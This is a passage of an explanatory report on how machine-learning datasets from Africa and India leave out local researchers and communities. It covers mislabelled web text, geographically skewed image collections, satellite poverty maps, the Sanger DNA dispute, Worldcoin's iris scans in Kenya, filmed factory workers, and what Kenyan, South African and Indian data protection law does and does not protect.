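Many researchers have posts in two countries, and studies count them differently. In the maternal health papers, 1,126 first authors worked only in poorer countries and another 171 had posts in both a poorer and a rich one. Chersich and colleagues counted both groups as poorer-country authors and found that they led 56.6% of the papers. Payedimarri and colleagues, like Young and colleagues, count anyone with a rich-country post as a rich-country author, which would lower the share to 49.1%. That difference of 7.5 percentage points is larger than any Chersich and colleagues found between two periods.

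Countries are also a poor stand-in for communities. A computer scientist in Lagos counts as a local author on a paper about any Nigerian language, even if no speaker of that language had a say in the work. When a language is spoken in several countries, it isn't obvious which country's researchers should count as local.

Authorship also doesn't show what each person contributed. Rees and colleagues could not tell whether local authors had shaped a study or been listed as a courtesy, and they could not identify people who deserved authorship but didn't receive it. The cancer papers contain some evidence of such omissions. In 10 of the 111 papers without an author from a middle-income country, the acknowledgements thanked investigators from those countries as a group without naming anyone.

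People who collect data seldom appear in either measure. Medical journals generally reserve authorship for those who also help write or revise the paper, and interviewers and transcribers rarely get the chance to do so. A survey can therefore have a Malawian professor as first author and pass every test described here even if none of its Malawian fieldworkers gets any credit.

Counts based on PubMed probably miss work that local researchers published at home, because PubMed covers American and European journals better than African ones. This would make the share of papers without local authors look too high. Chersich and colleagues reduced the problem by also searching African, Latin American and South-East Asian databases. Counts of papers also leave out unpublished research, and more than half the cancer trials that Payedimarri and colleagues identified had no published results.

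Rees and colleagues left out papers from the Global Burden of Disease project because these analyse existing datasets and are unlikely to be original research done in the region. Chersich and colleagues did not match modelling studies to countries for a similar reason. Both decisions are sensible in a study of fieldwork, and a worldwide analysis could hardly have an author from every country. But they exclude papers in which outsiders use data that other people collected. This is the most important omission for machine learning, because most parachute research in the field would take that form.

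### What a direct count would need

Counting how often machine learning research leaves out local researchers would have to begin with the data. Researchers could take every paper from a few leading conferences in one year, wherever the authors work, and list the datasets each paper used for training or testing. They would then trace each dataset to the place and community it came from. This would be slow because many datasets are built from older ones, and some records would not show where the data came from.

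To measure how often local researchers are left out, reviewers would note for each paper whether any author works where the data comes from, whether a local author is first or last, and whether the paper credits the people who made the dataset. A short questionnaire to the dataset's makers could establish whether they took part in the new study or knew about it. Reviewers would need to count papers about a single community's data separately from papers that merge 60 languages, where a missing local author means much less.

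The researchers would also have to decide whether to count papers, which shows who publishes with the data, or datasets, which shows who made it. Suppose that 500 papers use recordings of Kenyan speech and 300 of them have no Kenyan author. Local researchers are then absent from 60% of the papers. But if all 500 papers rely on the same five datasets, and Kenyan universities built and published all five, local researchers are absent from none of the datasets. Neither count would include a company that trained a product on the same recordings and published nothing.

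## What goes wrong in a dataset when its builders do not know the setting?

Abebe and colleagues named disregard for context as one cause of bad data sharing, and it can also damage the data itself. A team that doesn't know a place may mislabel what it collects or sort it into categories that don't fit, then run tests that miss both mistakes. Researchers have found such faults in text, photographs and maps. They mostly examined finished datasets and models and did not compare teams with and without local members. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence that local knowledge could have caught these faults than that a lack of it caused them.

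### Text filed under the wrong language

Developers who gather text from the web use one program to download pages in bulk and another, called a language identifier, to predict each page's language from its letter patterns. The identifier can assign only the languages its makers included.

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers, who together knew about 70 languages well, to check text from five large public datasets by hand. The volunteers examined 205 collections, each in one language or one pair of languages. They rated up to 100 random lines from each collection, marking a line as correct, as the wrong language, or as not language at all (a product code, for instance). In datasets meant for training translation programs, they also marked pairs of sentences that did not mean the same thing.

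The volunteers found no correct lines in 15 of the 205 collections, and fewer than half the lines were correct in 87. African languages were among the worst affected. One English sentence named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, while its supposed Dutch translation named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. The team also checked the labels in a sixth dataset, JW300, and found that 48 collections labelled as sign languages contained ordinary written text. The Zambian Sign Language collection paired English sentences with copies of themselves, probably because the source website had embedded videos with sign-language interpreters.

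The figure of 87 out of 205 probably overstates the problem in the datasets as a whole, because the team deliberately included the smallest collections. But the team also told volunteers to forgive minor errors, so the lines they passed may be worse than their ratings suggest.

The datasets' builders had missed these faults partly because of how they averaged. If every language counts equally, 72% of the sampled text in mC4, one of the five datasets, was correct. If each language counts in proportion to its size, the figure rises to 93%, because English alone makes up 36% of mC4 and its text is nearly perfect. Their tests also hid faults. CCAligned's builders tested the sentence pairs in their dataset, another of the five, by training translation programs for six European languages, which could not show that the Lingala text was mostly rubbish.

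People who didn't speak the language could find many of the errors. When volunteers who didn't know a language rated lines from CCAligned as right or wrong, they agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time. Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that a quick look at 100 lines can be enough to find serious problems, so the builders' first failure was not checking the data. But non-speakers could need up to two hours with dictionaries to check well-formed text, and they would struggle to notice sentences that are in the right language but sound unnatural.

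### One error from download to product

Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda. Shona is a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, while Kinyarwanda is spoken mostly in Rwanda and Uganda. The error arose when mC4's builders ran a language identifier called CLD3 on the crawled pages. CLD3 covered 107 languages but not Kinyarwanda, so it labeled the pages as a similar-looking language that it did cover.

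Someone familiar with the region could have prevented this before the program processed any pages, by checking which languages were missing from the list of 107 and considering how the program would mislabel them. After the labelling, a Shona speaker could have spotted the problem within minutes by reading a sample, and a Kinyarwanda speaker could have told the builders what the text really was.

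Developers then used the dataset to train mT5, a multilingual model. They tested it on six multilingual tasks, and it beat rival models. Good results across many languages do not show whether text labelled Shona is actually in Shona, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the error, although the developers could still have read the data.

Published accounts of this error do not follow it beyond the model, but suppose a clinic in Harare uses mT5 to build a Shona assistant. The first Shona speakers to check the work would be patients who notice that some replies are odd. By then the clinic would need a retrained model or a different one. The error also harms Rwandans, because a developer looking for Kinyarwanda text would not search a collection labelled Shona.

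### What crawlers still miss

Five years later, a University of Pretoria team that builds models for 40 African languages described the same problem in *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (Data Science for Social Impact, 2026). Only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, the free web archive that many developers start from, are in an African language, and the archive recognises just 28 such languages. The team writes that much of the seemingly missing text was there under the wrong label. Developers who select text by its language label will miss a Hausa page labelled as Arabic or a Chichewa forum post labelled as English. The team does not estimate how many pages this affects, and the 0.057% presumably depends on the same faulty labels.

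*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of language identifiers that the team helped to build. Speakers labelled 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages and dialects. GlotLID, a leading identifier, scored 68.6 out of 100 on this text, compared with 96.5 on a standard test made of clean, professionally translated sentences. Some of the drop may come from the mix of languages, since the standard test score covers 204 languages and the web text score covers 96, but the errors seem to come from messy text. GlotLID labelled an Uzbek page of birthday greetings as Hausa and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho.

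Even rare language identification errors can ruin a small language's dataset. Suppose a crawl contains a million English pages and 500 in Northern Sotho, and the language identifier mislabels one in every thousand English pages as Northern Sotho. This adds 1,000 English pages to the 500 real ones, so two thirds of the pages labeled Northern Sotho are in English.

General-purpose chatbot models were no substitute for dedicated language identifiers. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues pooled their test with five others, GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, while GlotLID, a dedicated identifier, scored 90.6. Every tool's real performance may be worse than its score, because the team used existing identifiers to find text for speakers to label. Text that all of those identifiers missed never reached a speaker, and some volunteers had hardly anything to label.

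Other African text was missing because the crawler had never visited it. The Pretoria team asked 85 contributors in 19 countries for web addresses, and they supplied 700 in 34 languages. The next crawl added 343,000 African-language pages, and the number of pages in Setswana rose by 279%. Data Science for Social Impact credits the campaign with the increase, which is plausible, but other changes between the two crawls could also have contributed.

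The team then cut a shortlist of 892,000 pages to 109,062 by keeping only those on which two identifiers agreed. This removes much of the rubbish but also loses real text that either program misreads. Kreutzer and colleagues found the same trade-off in 2021, when a stricter filter raised the share of correct Lingala from 8% to 80% but discarded half the correct sentences.

### Photographs and the categories they go into

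Image datasets have similar gaps. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) studied ImageNet and Open Images, two collections then widely used to train object-recognition programs. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures with a traceable country of origin came from the United States, and about 2% from India.

The team asked people in Hyderabad to find pictures of bridegrooms from communities they identified with. When a program trained on ImageNet misread these pictures, it tended to label them "chain mail", a kind of armour. The team also ranked bridegroom photographs from several countries by how confidently a program trained on Open Images recognised them as bridegrooms. The American photographs clustered at the confident end, while those from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread across the scale. The study plots these results without giving error rates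 by country, so it shows that the program was less reliable on Ethiopian and Pakistani weddings but not how often it was wrong.

For several years, better models did not close the performance gaps between regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (2023) found that scores on standard benchmarks had improved 2.5 times as much as performance on photographs from around the world, and that the gaps between regions had nearly tripled with the best models.

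Large image datasets are still geographically unbalanced. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find place names in the English captions of three datasets and match them to countries. For 20 everyday things such as houses and flags, it traced 48% of the located pictures to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. South America's share was 26.4% in Spanish captions, so collecting in English accounts for part of the imbalance.

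Newer tests include questions about local life, not just the names of objects. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 95% of picture questions correctly for China and 67% for Algeria. Another model, PaliGemma2-10B, answered only 62% correctly for China, so the countries with low accuracy vary from model to model.

For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), native speakers in 12 African countries wrote questions in 15 languages about pictures. Models that anyone can download got almost none of the questions in African languages right when they had to answer in their own words. Larger versions did little better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better and performed about as well in African languages as in English. The test has no matching questions about Europe or America, so it can't show how much harder African culture in particular is for the models.

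A picture from the right place can still end up in the wrong category. Dollar Street is a set of household photographs from 63 countries, often used to test whether AI models work for poorer families. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Culture Affordance Atlas* that it files a clay pot and a cooler box under "refrigerator". A picture from Malawi labelled "toothpaste" shows charcoal, which the household used to clean teeth. On average, 38% of the pictures under a label showed something else, although the team relied on GPT-4o, itself an AI model, to flag the mismatches. The team also looked for 100 of the rarest objects in the category lists of seven well-known datasets, and 34 appeared in none of them.

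The team then replaced the object labels with descriptions of each object's purpose, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", which covers a straw mat as well as a bed. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer households by a median of 6 percentage points for one model and 11 for another, without new pictures or retraining. The first model also retrieved fewer correct pictures overall, partly because it matched some descriptions to the wrong objects, such as returning pictures of dishes in a search for things that clean dishes.

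### Poverty maps made from satellite images

Surveys of household poverty are expensive, so researchers try to predict poverty from satellite images. They match survey or census results with images of the same places, train a program to find what distinguishes rich places from poor ones, and apply it where nobody has done a survey. The University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping* describes two ways of doing this. In one, researchers choose features people can recognize, such as roads, buildings and vegetation, and relate them to the survey results. In the other, a deep-learning program finds its own patterns in the raw image.

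Raw images can give better predictions. The World Bank's *Poverty Mapping* mentions a deep-learning model that beat simpler ones, but adds that such models combine millions of features in ways that are very hard to follow. Recent poverty maps have often reached accuracies of 70–90%.

Watmough, Brockington and colleagues (2025), in *A perspective on the interpretability of poverty maps derived from Earth Observation*, argue that predictions from raw images appear highly accurate but often prove flawed when someone examines them in a particular place. The paper is a review by specialists, not a new experiment, and it does not establish how often the maps fail.

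A wealth map can be accurate overall but wrong about most of one district. Suppose that a country has ten districts with 100 villages each. In nine of them, only richer families have metal roofs, but in the tenth, a charity gave metal roofs to everyone after a cyclone. A program that has learned to associate metal roofs with wealth is right about 96% of the villages in the first nine districts and 36% in the tenth, which is 90% overall. A ministry that used the resulting map to distribute aid would pass over most of the tenth district, although any resident could have told the map's builders why the roofs there were metal.

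There is some direct evidence that knowing how people live improves the predictions. In a 2019 study led by Watmough, a method that accounted for how households use the land around them did 10% better than one that didn't. Useful signs included the size of the buildings in a family compound and the amount of bare ground inside it. The news site Mongabay noted in its report on the study that wealth can vary between households in a single village. A coarse image would blur those differences.

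Watmough and colleagues want maps that use features with a clear local meaning, such as road quality or building materials, so that local people and officials can challenge them. *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction* (2022) had similarly argued three years earlier that this research would be of little use beyond a narrow group unless people could see what in an image had produced a poverty estimate.

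### Would more data solve the problem?

Perhaps a shortage of data causes all these faults. Kreutzer and colleagues found that smaller collections tended to be worse in all five datasets. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that educational documents machine-translated into Swahili were better training material than existing high-quality Swahili collections, and it suggests that scarcity itself lowers quality. Even the Edinburgh researchers say they need more and better training data, which they can't afford.

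The best evidence for this view comes from *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), in which Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same model on 10 billion and on 100 billion captioned pictures, using equal computing power. Scores on standard Western tests hardly changed, but the model trained on more pictures identified where Dollar Street photographs came from with 41.7% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the other. It also performed better in less common languages such as Telugu, which makes up under 0.04% of the web.

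More data made much less difference to recognising what was in the photographs. The largest model's error rate in naming the objects in Dollar Street pictures fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%, and the team projects that it would level off at about 44% however long training continued. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test's labels. For example, a model that recognises a clay pot is marked wrong if the test labels the pot "refrigerator".

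More data helps most when a model has seen too few examples of something, such as Telugu captions or Ethiopian weddings, and the new data must include those examples. *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited progress of African-language models in areas such as mathematics partly to text that covers some subjects and not others. More text on the subjects already covered would presumably do little to improve the models' mathematics.

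Adding more data does not correct wrong labels. If CLD3 can't recognise Kinyarwanda, a crawl ten times the size will mislabel about ten times as much Kinyarwanda as Shona. CCAligned had more than a million sentence pairs for Javanese, but only 5% of those sampled were correct. More data does not fix bad filtering either. Developers often discard images that an existing model scores as poor matches for their captions, and Wang and colleagues found that this reduces cultural variety even in a dataset of 100 billion examples. Developers need to know what a filter discards before they can decide to change it.

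Kreutzer and colleagues compared the quality of a translation model's output in 21 languages with the amount and quality of its training data. Output quality had a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.66 with the amount of data, 0.44 with the share of correct sentences, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences. With so few languages these figures are rough, but they suggest that a team can gain both by collecting more text and by having someone check the text it already has.

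Residents do not have to supply all of that judgement. Nwatu and colleagues, who work at American universities, used GPT-4o to write their descriptions and supported them with ethnographic records. They still had three people in each of seven countries check a sample of the descriptions, and those people rejected about one in ten.

Local people do not always agree on the right label. In the CommonLID project, when two speakers labeled the same line differently, more than half of the disputes were over which variety of Arabic it was. These varieties blend gradually into one another, so adding more Arabic text would not settle where one ends and the next begins. But a developer who sees the disagreements can learn that a single label is too crude, which would not be apparent from an identifier that returns one answer for every line.

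## What do communities lose, and has the law protected them?

People who supply data can lose out even when the dataset is excellent, whereas a faulty dataset mostly harms the people who use the products built on it. Suppliers may lose credit for the data, the chance to use it first, control over later uses, and income from products, and they may no longer be willing to take part in future research. These losses have different causes, so a law that prevents one may not prevent the others.

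### How each loss arises

Credit tends to go to whoever publishes first, so a local team can lose it to a better-equipped group that publishes sooner. The first paper also sets the interpretation that later ones cite. Leslie and colleagues warn that outsiders who use African data also get to narrate African stories, and sometimes contribute to the deficit narrative.

A community loses some control each time someone who holds its data passes it on. For *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*, Singh and Moodley (2021) interviewed 25 people who run, use or oversee collections of biological samples. One complained that people who work with a sample "just see it as colourless liquid". Singh and Moodley suggest that accountability weakens further when a collection shares its samples with scientists who never met the donors.

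Companies usually pay for data once, if at all, and can sell the resulting product for years. The income a community forgoes is hard to estimate because most research never becomes a product. The review *Science and Society* notes that genomics in Africa has been slow to reach clinics and markets. People also disagree about who deserves the proceeds. In *Benefit sharing in genomic and biobanking research in Uganda*, researchers feared losing control of exported samples but thought partners in rich countries were entitled to most of the money, since they had paid for the work. Members of Ugandan ethics committees cared more about a fair share for local communities.

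People who feel misled may turn away the next research team, even one that would have treated them well. A panel of 13 African scientists warned that consent forms can fuel distrust when they give participants little control over later uses, according to *Give African research participants more say in genomic data, say scientists* (2021). If studies never take place as a result, patients who would have benefited from them also lose.

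### African DNA at the Sanger Institute

In March 2019, Stellenbosch University in South Africa told the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics laboratory near Cambridge, England, to return Indigenous people's DNA samples and the data derived from them. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reports that the donors were told researchers would use the samples to study "population history and human evolution". Neither the university nor the institute mentions paying the donors in its account.

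In *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, a case study co-written by a Stellenbosch employee, Malherbe and Harriman trace how the samples reached Sanger. Stellenbosch sent them to a university in the United States under a contract that barred transfer to third parties without its written consent. They then went to a second American university, and from there to Sanger, without that consent. Malherbe and Harriman blame the American partner for failing to uphold the contract when a researcher left. They also point to a difference in law, since South Africa treats extracted DNA as human tissue and the United States does not.

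Singh and Moodley, who also work at Stellenbosch, give a different account of which transfer broke the agreement. They say the contract allowed the transfer to Sanger, and the trouble began when the institute allegedly shared the samples with a third party to make gene chips, which are used for rapid genetic testing.

Whistleblowers at the Wellcome Sanger Institute had raised the alarm, and two of them lost their jobs in 2019 (Sansom, *Genetics and ethics*, 2020). The institute denied any wrongdoing. It announced in *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released* (2018) that a barrister had not upheld a complaint about wrongful commercial exploitation. In a later statement, *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*, it said that intellectual property lawyers had found no breach of contract, that it had not pursued one employee's commercial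 proposal, and that it had earned nothing from the research.

Those reviews carry some weight, but Sanger and its governing body commissioned them. *Sanger whistle-blowers dispute findings that cleared management of bullying* (Else, 2018) reported that current and former staff considered the barrister's investigation flawed. Malherbe and Harriman still write that Sanger used the material commercially. Both sides accept that someone at the institute proposed commercial use and that the proposal damaged relations with African partners.

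By mid-October 2019, Sanger had assured Stellenbosch in writing that the activities had stopped. Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study* reported that the university believed it had all the remaining samples back and said the data was on its way. TimesLIVE reported the same day that the university had recovered neither the samples nor the data.

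Sanger had also approached Stellenbosch University about sharing benefits, though only after the whistleblowing. The university refused because the donors had consented to research, not to commercial use. The refusal protected the donors' control over their DNA but ruled out any income from it. *Core issues, case studies, and the need for expanded Legacy African American genomics* predicts that the affair will add to distrust of genetic research. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how many people agreed to take part before and after 2019.

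### Iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human. Its operators began collecting data in Kenya in May 2021 with a device called the Orb, which captures images of the face and irises. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered, a quarter of all users worldwide, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

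Each person who signed up could receive 25 cryptocurrency tokens, worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings, or $45 to $50. If all 350,000 had received the full amount, the tokens would have been worth roughly $16 million to $18 million.

The scans were also used to train AI. Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, told Kenya's data protection regulator in 2022 that the project's first stage was a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". Its consent form combined several permissions into a single agreement, including permission to compare people's identifiers, improve algorithms, train AI models on iris images and send the data abroad. Government investigators found that some staff had installed the app for users and accepted the terms on their behalf.

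The regulator discovered the collection in March 2022 and in June told the company to restrict it. The company said in July that it had stopped scanning, but in September its lawyers announced that it would go ahead with processing. The authorities suspended the project in August 2023. Five civil-society organisations then sued, led by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) had objected that Worldcoin targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion.

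Worldcoin's companies replied that people had joined voluntarily and with informed consent, and that nobody had exchanged data for ordinary money. They also argued that organisations could not sue, because only individuals had had their eyes scanned. Their local agent said that users could withdraw and delete their data.

The High Court of Kenya ruled for the organisations in May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The judge gave the companies seven days to destroy the biometric data under the regulator's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more with the Orb unless they first assessed the risks adequately and stopped using cryptocurrency to induce consent.

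The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion of all the unlawfully collected data. Its director, Nora Mbagathi, said people in Africa in particular are seen as "an extractable data source". RegTech Africa reports the regulator's confirmation more narrowly, as covering scans from the 2023 enrolment. The machine-learning phase began two years earlier, so this report leaves unclear whether the earliest scans were also deleted.

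### Cameras on Indian factory workers

In April 2026 a video of Indian garment workers sewing with cameras strapped to their heads spread widely online. Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* (2026) traced it to a factory in Gurugram, near Delhi, owned by the clothing manufacturer Pearl Global Industries. Developers call such first-person video "egocentric data" and hope robots can learn to copy human movements from it. Thousands of workers have worn these cameras, and AI companies buy the footage, according to DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026).

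TelecomLive's *Egocentric data collection fuels AI robotics growth in India* describes an electronics factory in Ahmedabad where about 50 people wear cameras on their foreheads as they assemble and box components. Other workers then label the video and check its quality before it goes to customers who train robots.

At a garment factory outside Delhi, human resources staff told tailors that the cameras would show clients the quality of their work, which would bring more orders and pay rises for everyone. The tailors suspected that the real purpose was AI, according to The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026). Ankush Yadav, a young tailor, and his friends prised the cameras open and played the memory cards on their phones. Yadav told The Wire that the footage came in three-minute clips and included their voices as well as their hands.

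GoodElectronics, a network that monitors the electronics industry, summarises a *Guardian* investigation which found that factories were paid for the filming. Many workers did not fully know how the recordings would be used, or that technology companies could buy them. DW reports that employers see gains in efficiency and profit, while workers fear surveillance and losing their jobs. The tailors resisted on the factory floor rather than in court, and in July 2026 DW still described the filming as current practice.

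Strangers can also get such footage for free. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K* offers part of a collection of head-camera video from factories for download, and labels that part's source "Factory 51". The card is not evidence about the tailors near Delhi, but it shows that a dataset can record a worker's skills without the worker's name.

Only the DNA dispute began as academic research, and it is an imperfect example of parachute research because a South African university was a partner from the start. The Kenyan scans and Indian films are extractive data collection by businesses, with no research paper for anyone to co-author. The Indian case also shows that a local employer may be the first to profit. But in all three disputes, the people who supplied the data knew much less than the collector about its later uses and had little say in them.

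### What data protection law can do

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 allowed the court to test whether people had really consented, require the companies to assess the risks, and order them to delete the data.

The Act requires consent to be express, unequivocal, free, specific and informed. The High Court of Kenya found that the Worldcoin sign-ups did not meet several of these requirements. Tokens put pressure on poor people to agree, the explanations were vague, and one form covered many uses. Under the Act's regulations, a company needs separate consent for each operation, so a person could agree to an iris scan for a digital identity but refuse to let anyone train a model on the scan. CIPIT points out that the company must also prove that the user consented.

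An impact assessment is a written account of how a project could harm people and what the collector will do about it. Kenyan law requires one before any high-risk processing begins, when a regulator can still demand changes. Tools for Humanity submitted its assessment in June 2022, about a year after the scanning started, and the regulator found it inadequate. The companies had also sent data abroad without showing that it would be safe there, as the law requires. This requirement matters for parachute research in general because it applies when data leaves the country, even if no researcher enters it.

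Deletion is the strongest remedy, but the court did not order it until almost three years after the regulator's first instruction. In the meantime, the regulator asked another judge for orders to secure the data and establish its status, and the companies strenuously opposed the request (Kenya Law, 2024).

South African law also limits what researchers may do with data they already hold. The Protection of Personal Information Act requires them to collect data for a specific purpose and to keep later uses compatible with it. However, Singh and Moodley point out that the national guidelines on health research accept broad consent, in which donors agree in advance to studies not yet planned. They found that researchers were often confused about which type of consent to use, and six of their 25 interviewees did not know the different models. Institutions must also sign a contract when they share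 human samples and associated data, as Thaldar, Botes and Nienaber (2020) explain in *South Africa's new standard material transfer agreement*. Stellenbosch had such a contract but, by its own account, still lost track of the DNA.

### What the law leaves out

Data protection law protects individuals. Under Kenya's Act, only a data subject or someone they authorise can complain to the regulator. The five organisations could go to court because Kenya's constitution lets associations sue in the public interest, which many countries do not allow. But they were defending the privacy of each person who had been scanned. If they had wanted to protect a language community or an ethnic group from harmful statistics about the group as a whole (the problem of group privacy), the Act would have helped them little.

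According to *Nigerian court says Truecaller's consent doesn't cover contacts* (Eleanya, 2026), the Lagos High Court held that Truecaller, an app that identifies callers, cannot rely on one person's consent to process another person's phone number. By the same logic, a village head could not sign away the villagers' personal data, and a tailor who agreed to wear a camera could not consent for the colleague at the next machine. This protects individuals from other people's decisions about their data, but it does not give the village a right to decide together.

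These laws do not cover credit, and they can even make it harder to give, since the usual way to protect people in a dataset is to remove their names. A fieldworker or storyteller who wants recognition needs a contract, copyright or a publisher's rule.

Data that identifies nobody generally falls outside data protection law. Kenya's Data Protection Act defines a data subject as an identified or identifiable person, so a properly anonymised dataset has no data subjects who could complain about its use. A company could remove the identifying details from farm records, sell them to a fertiliser firm and owe the farmers nothing. Voices and faces are harder to anonymise, because a recording may still identify the person without a name attached.

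The Kenyan order covers the biometric data that the companies collected but does not mention trained models, which can keep working after the images used to train them are deleted. A model that can reproduce someone's iris arguably still contains personal data, but the judgment does not address this. Regulators can go further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A similar order in Kenya would have required someone to establish which models had been trained on the scans.

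People may not get money either. The judge in the Worldcoin case awarded no compensation and declined to make the government issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data, accepting that officials were already working on legislation. In November 2026 another Kenyan judge set aside a 1.25 million shilling award against a clinic over its cameras because the clinic had not had a hearing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* that the judge also said the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages. The complaint returns to the regulator in January 2027.

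Indian workers have less protection for now. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the rules issued in November 2025 postponed its main duties by 18 months, to May 2027, so they did not yet apply to the filming that caused the outcry in April 2026. When they do apply, consent will have to be free, specific and informed, much as in Kenya. But the Act lets employers process personal data without consent for "the purposes of employment". A factory might claim that this covers filming its tailors, although it would be hard to argue that it also covers selling the video to a robotics company. Only organisations that the government designates as significant will have to assess the impact of their projects. Fines will go to the state, and the Act gives workers no right to compensation.

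Academic researchers get more leeway than companies. India's Act exempts research that follows official standards and does not lead to decisions about particular people. Kenya's Act treats research as compatible with the data's original purpose, provided the published results identify nobody. These exemptions make useful studies possible, but they also mean a foreign team could leave out every local colleague, publish anonymized results and still comply with the law.

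### Should people be free to sell their data?

Some people are glad of the work. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) reports that Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old in Chennai, films her own housework for robot developers at 250 rupees an hour. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked. She knows what the footage is for and says she may get a robot herself one day.

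A ban on such collection would cost her the income, while the developer could hire someone else. It would also treat her as unable to judge a bargain that she seems to understand well. The Kenyan judge wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" with tokens. A critic could reply that if needing the money makes an offer suspect, only people who don't need it can accept, which leaves poor people with fewer choices than rich ones.

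The reply is a reasonable argument against a general ban on payment, but it does not justify the Kenyan sign-ups. People cannot weigh a bargain if an agent has accepted the terms for them. An iris is also harder to replace than a password if someone misuses the data. The organisations that sued complained that anyone who withdrew consent would lose the tokens, and under Kenya's regulations consent is not free if withdrawing it brings a penalty. The regulations do not list payment itself among the things that invalidate consent. A flat fee for an hour's work that people keep if they later withdraw might therefore be lawful, though the court's order against inducement by cryptocurrency leaves some doubt.

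Sriramyachandra can put the camera down, but the tailors near Delhi would have to refuse their employer, who had given them another explanation for the filming. Filming can also harm people who did not agree to it. A camera in a kitchen may record a child or a visitor, and a robot that learns from one tailor may replace another. Paying the person who wears the camera does not compensate these people. Because she is paid by the hour, Sriramyachandra would earn 2,500 rupees for ten hours of housework however many times the developer sold the video.

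Tekola, in *Helicopter research is bad but there are other extractive and unethical practices*, takes a stricter line: "no research is better than extractive research". Tekola borrows a definition under which research is extractive when the researchers clearly gain and the community's gains remain elusive. A fair wage is a definite gain, so this position is less paternalistic than it sounds. The harder disagreement is about who decides whether the gain is large enough. Stellenbosch decided for its donors when it turned down a share of the benefits from their DNA, and only then sought the community's support for its plan to get the samples back. Stellenbosch was right that the old consent forms did not permit a commercial deal, but it could have asked the donors whether they wanted to sign new ones.

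## Does open data help the communities it comes from?

Stellenbosch University could demand its donors' DNA back because a contract limited how other institutions could use it. A university that releases data under an open licence gives up that power. Supporters of open data think communities still gain more than they lose, while critics think most of the gain goes to rich companies abroad.

### What openness makes possible

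Google and five African partners, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, spent about three years recording speech that anyone can now use. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, which covers 27 languages. For 19 of them, more than 5,000 people described pictures in their own words, and paid local experts transcribed about 2,340 hours of the recordings. The African partners led the work and own the data.

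*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) used the recordings to train small speech recognisers. The team, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Rwanda, did not have to pay for the data or ask for it. Averaged over the 19 languages, one of their small models had a word error rate of 36.2, meaning 36.2 wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. Omnilingual-7B, a Meta model more than 20 times its size, which had not been trained on the new data, scored 52.3. The team gave away more than 100 trained models.

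The benefit varied by language. For Wolaytta, spoken in Ethiopia, the lowest error rate fell from 85.2 to 36.6, but for Lingala an existing model was slightly better than any the team trained.

Outsiders can also check open data. Kreutzer and colleagues' volunteers found whole collections filed under the wrong language because they could read the files. Olufemi and colleagues found truncated and misaligned transcripts in the Google collection and removed roughly 8,000 clips before using it.

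Open collections can help languages that no company has much reason to record. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found speech datasets for 111 African languages, though most of the continent's languages were still missing. It attributes the larger datasets partly to open licensing. *Swivuriso* (2025), which describes a South African speech dataset, notes that many researchers, particularly those in poorer countries, struggle to obtain restricted data, so free access matters especially to them.

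### Copyright and access in three African projects

*How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright* (Okorie and Marivate, 2024) covers three groups that build technology for African languages: Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers; Ghana NLP; and KenCorpus, a project of three Kenyan universities. It was written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and is partly an insider's account, since Marivate co-founded Masakhane.

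All three groups owe much of their growth to openness. People have downloaded KenCorpus more than 500,000 times, and Ghana NLP's translation app has thousands of users. The download count doesn't show how many of those people were in Kenya or what they did with the data.

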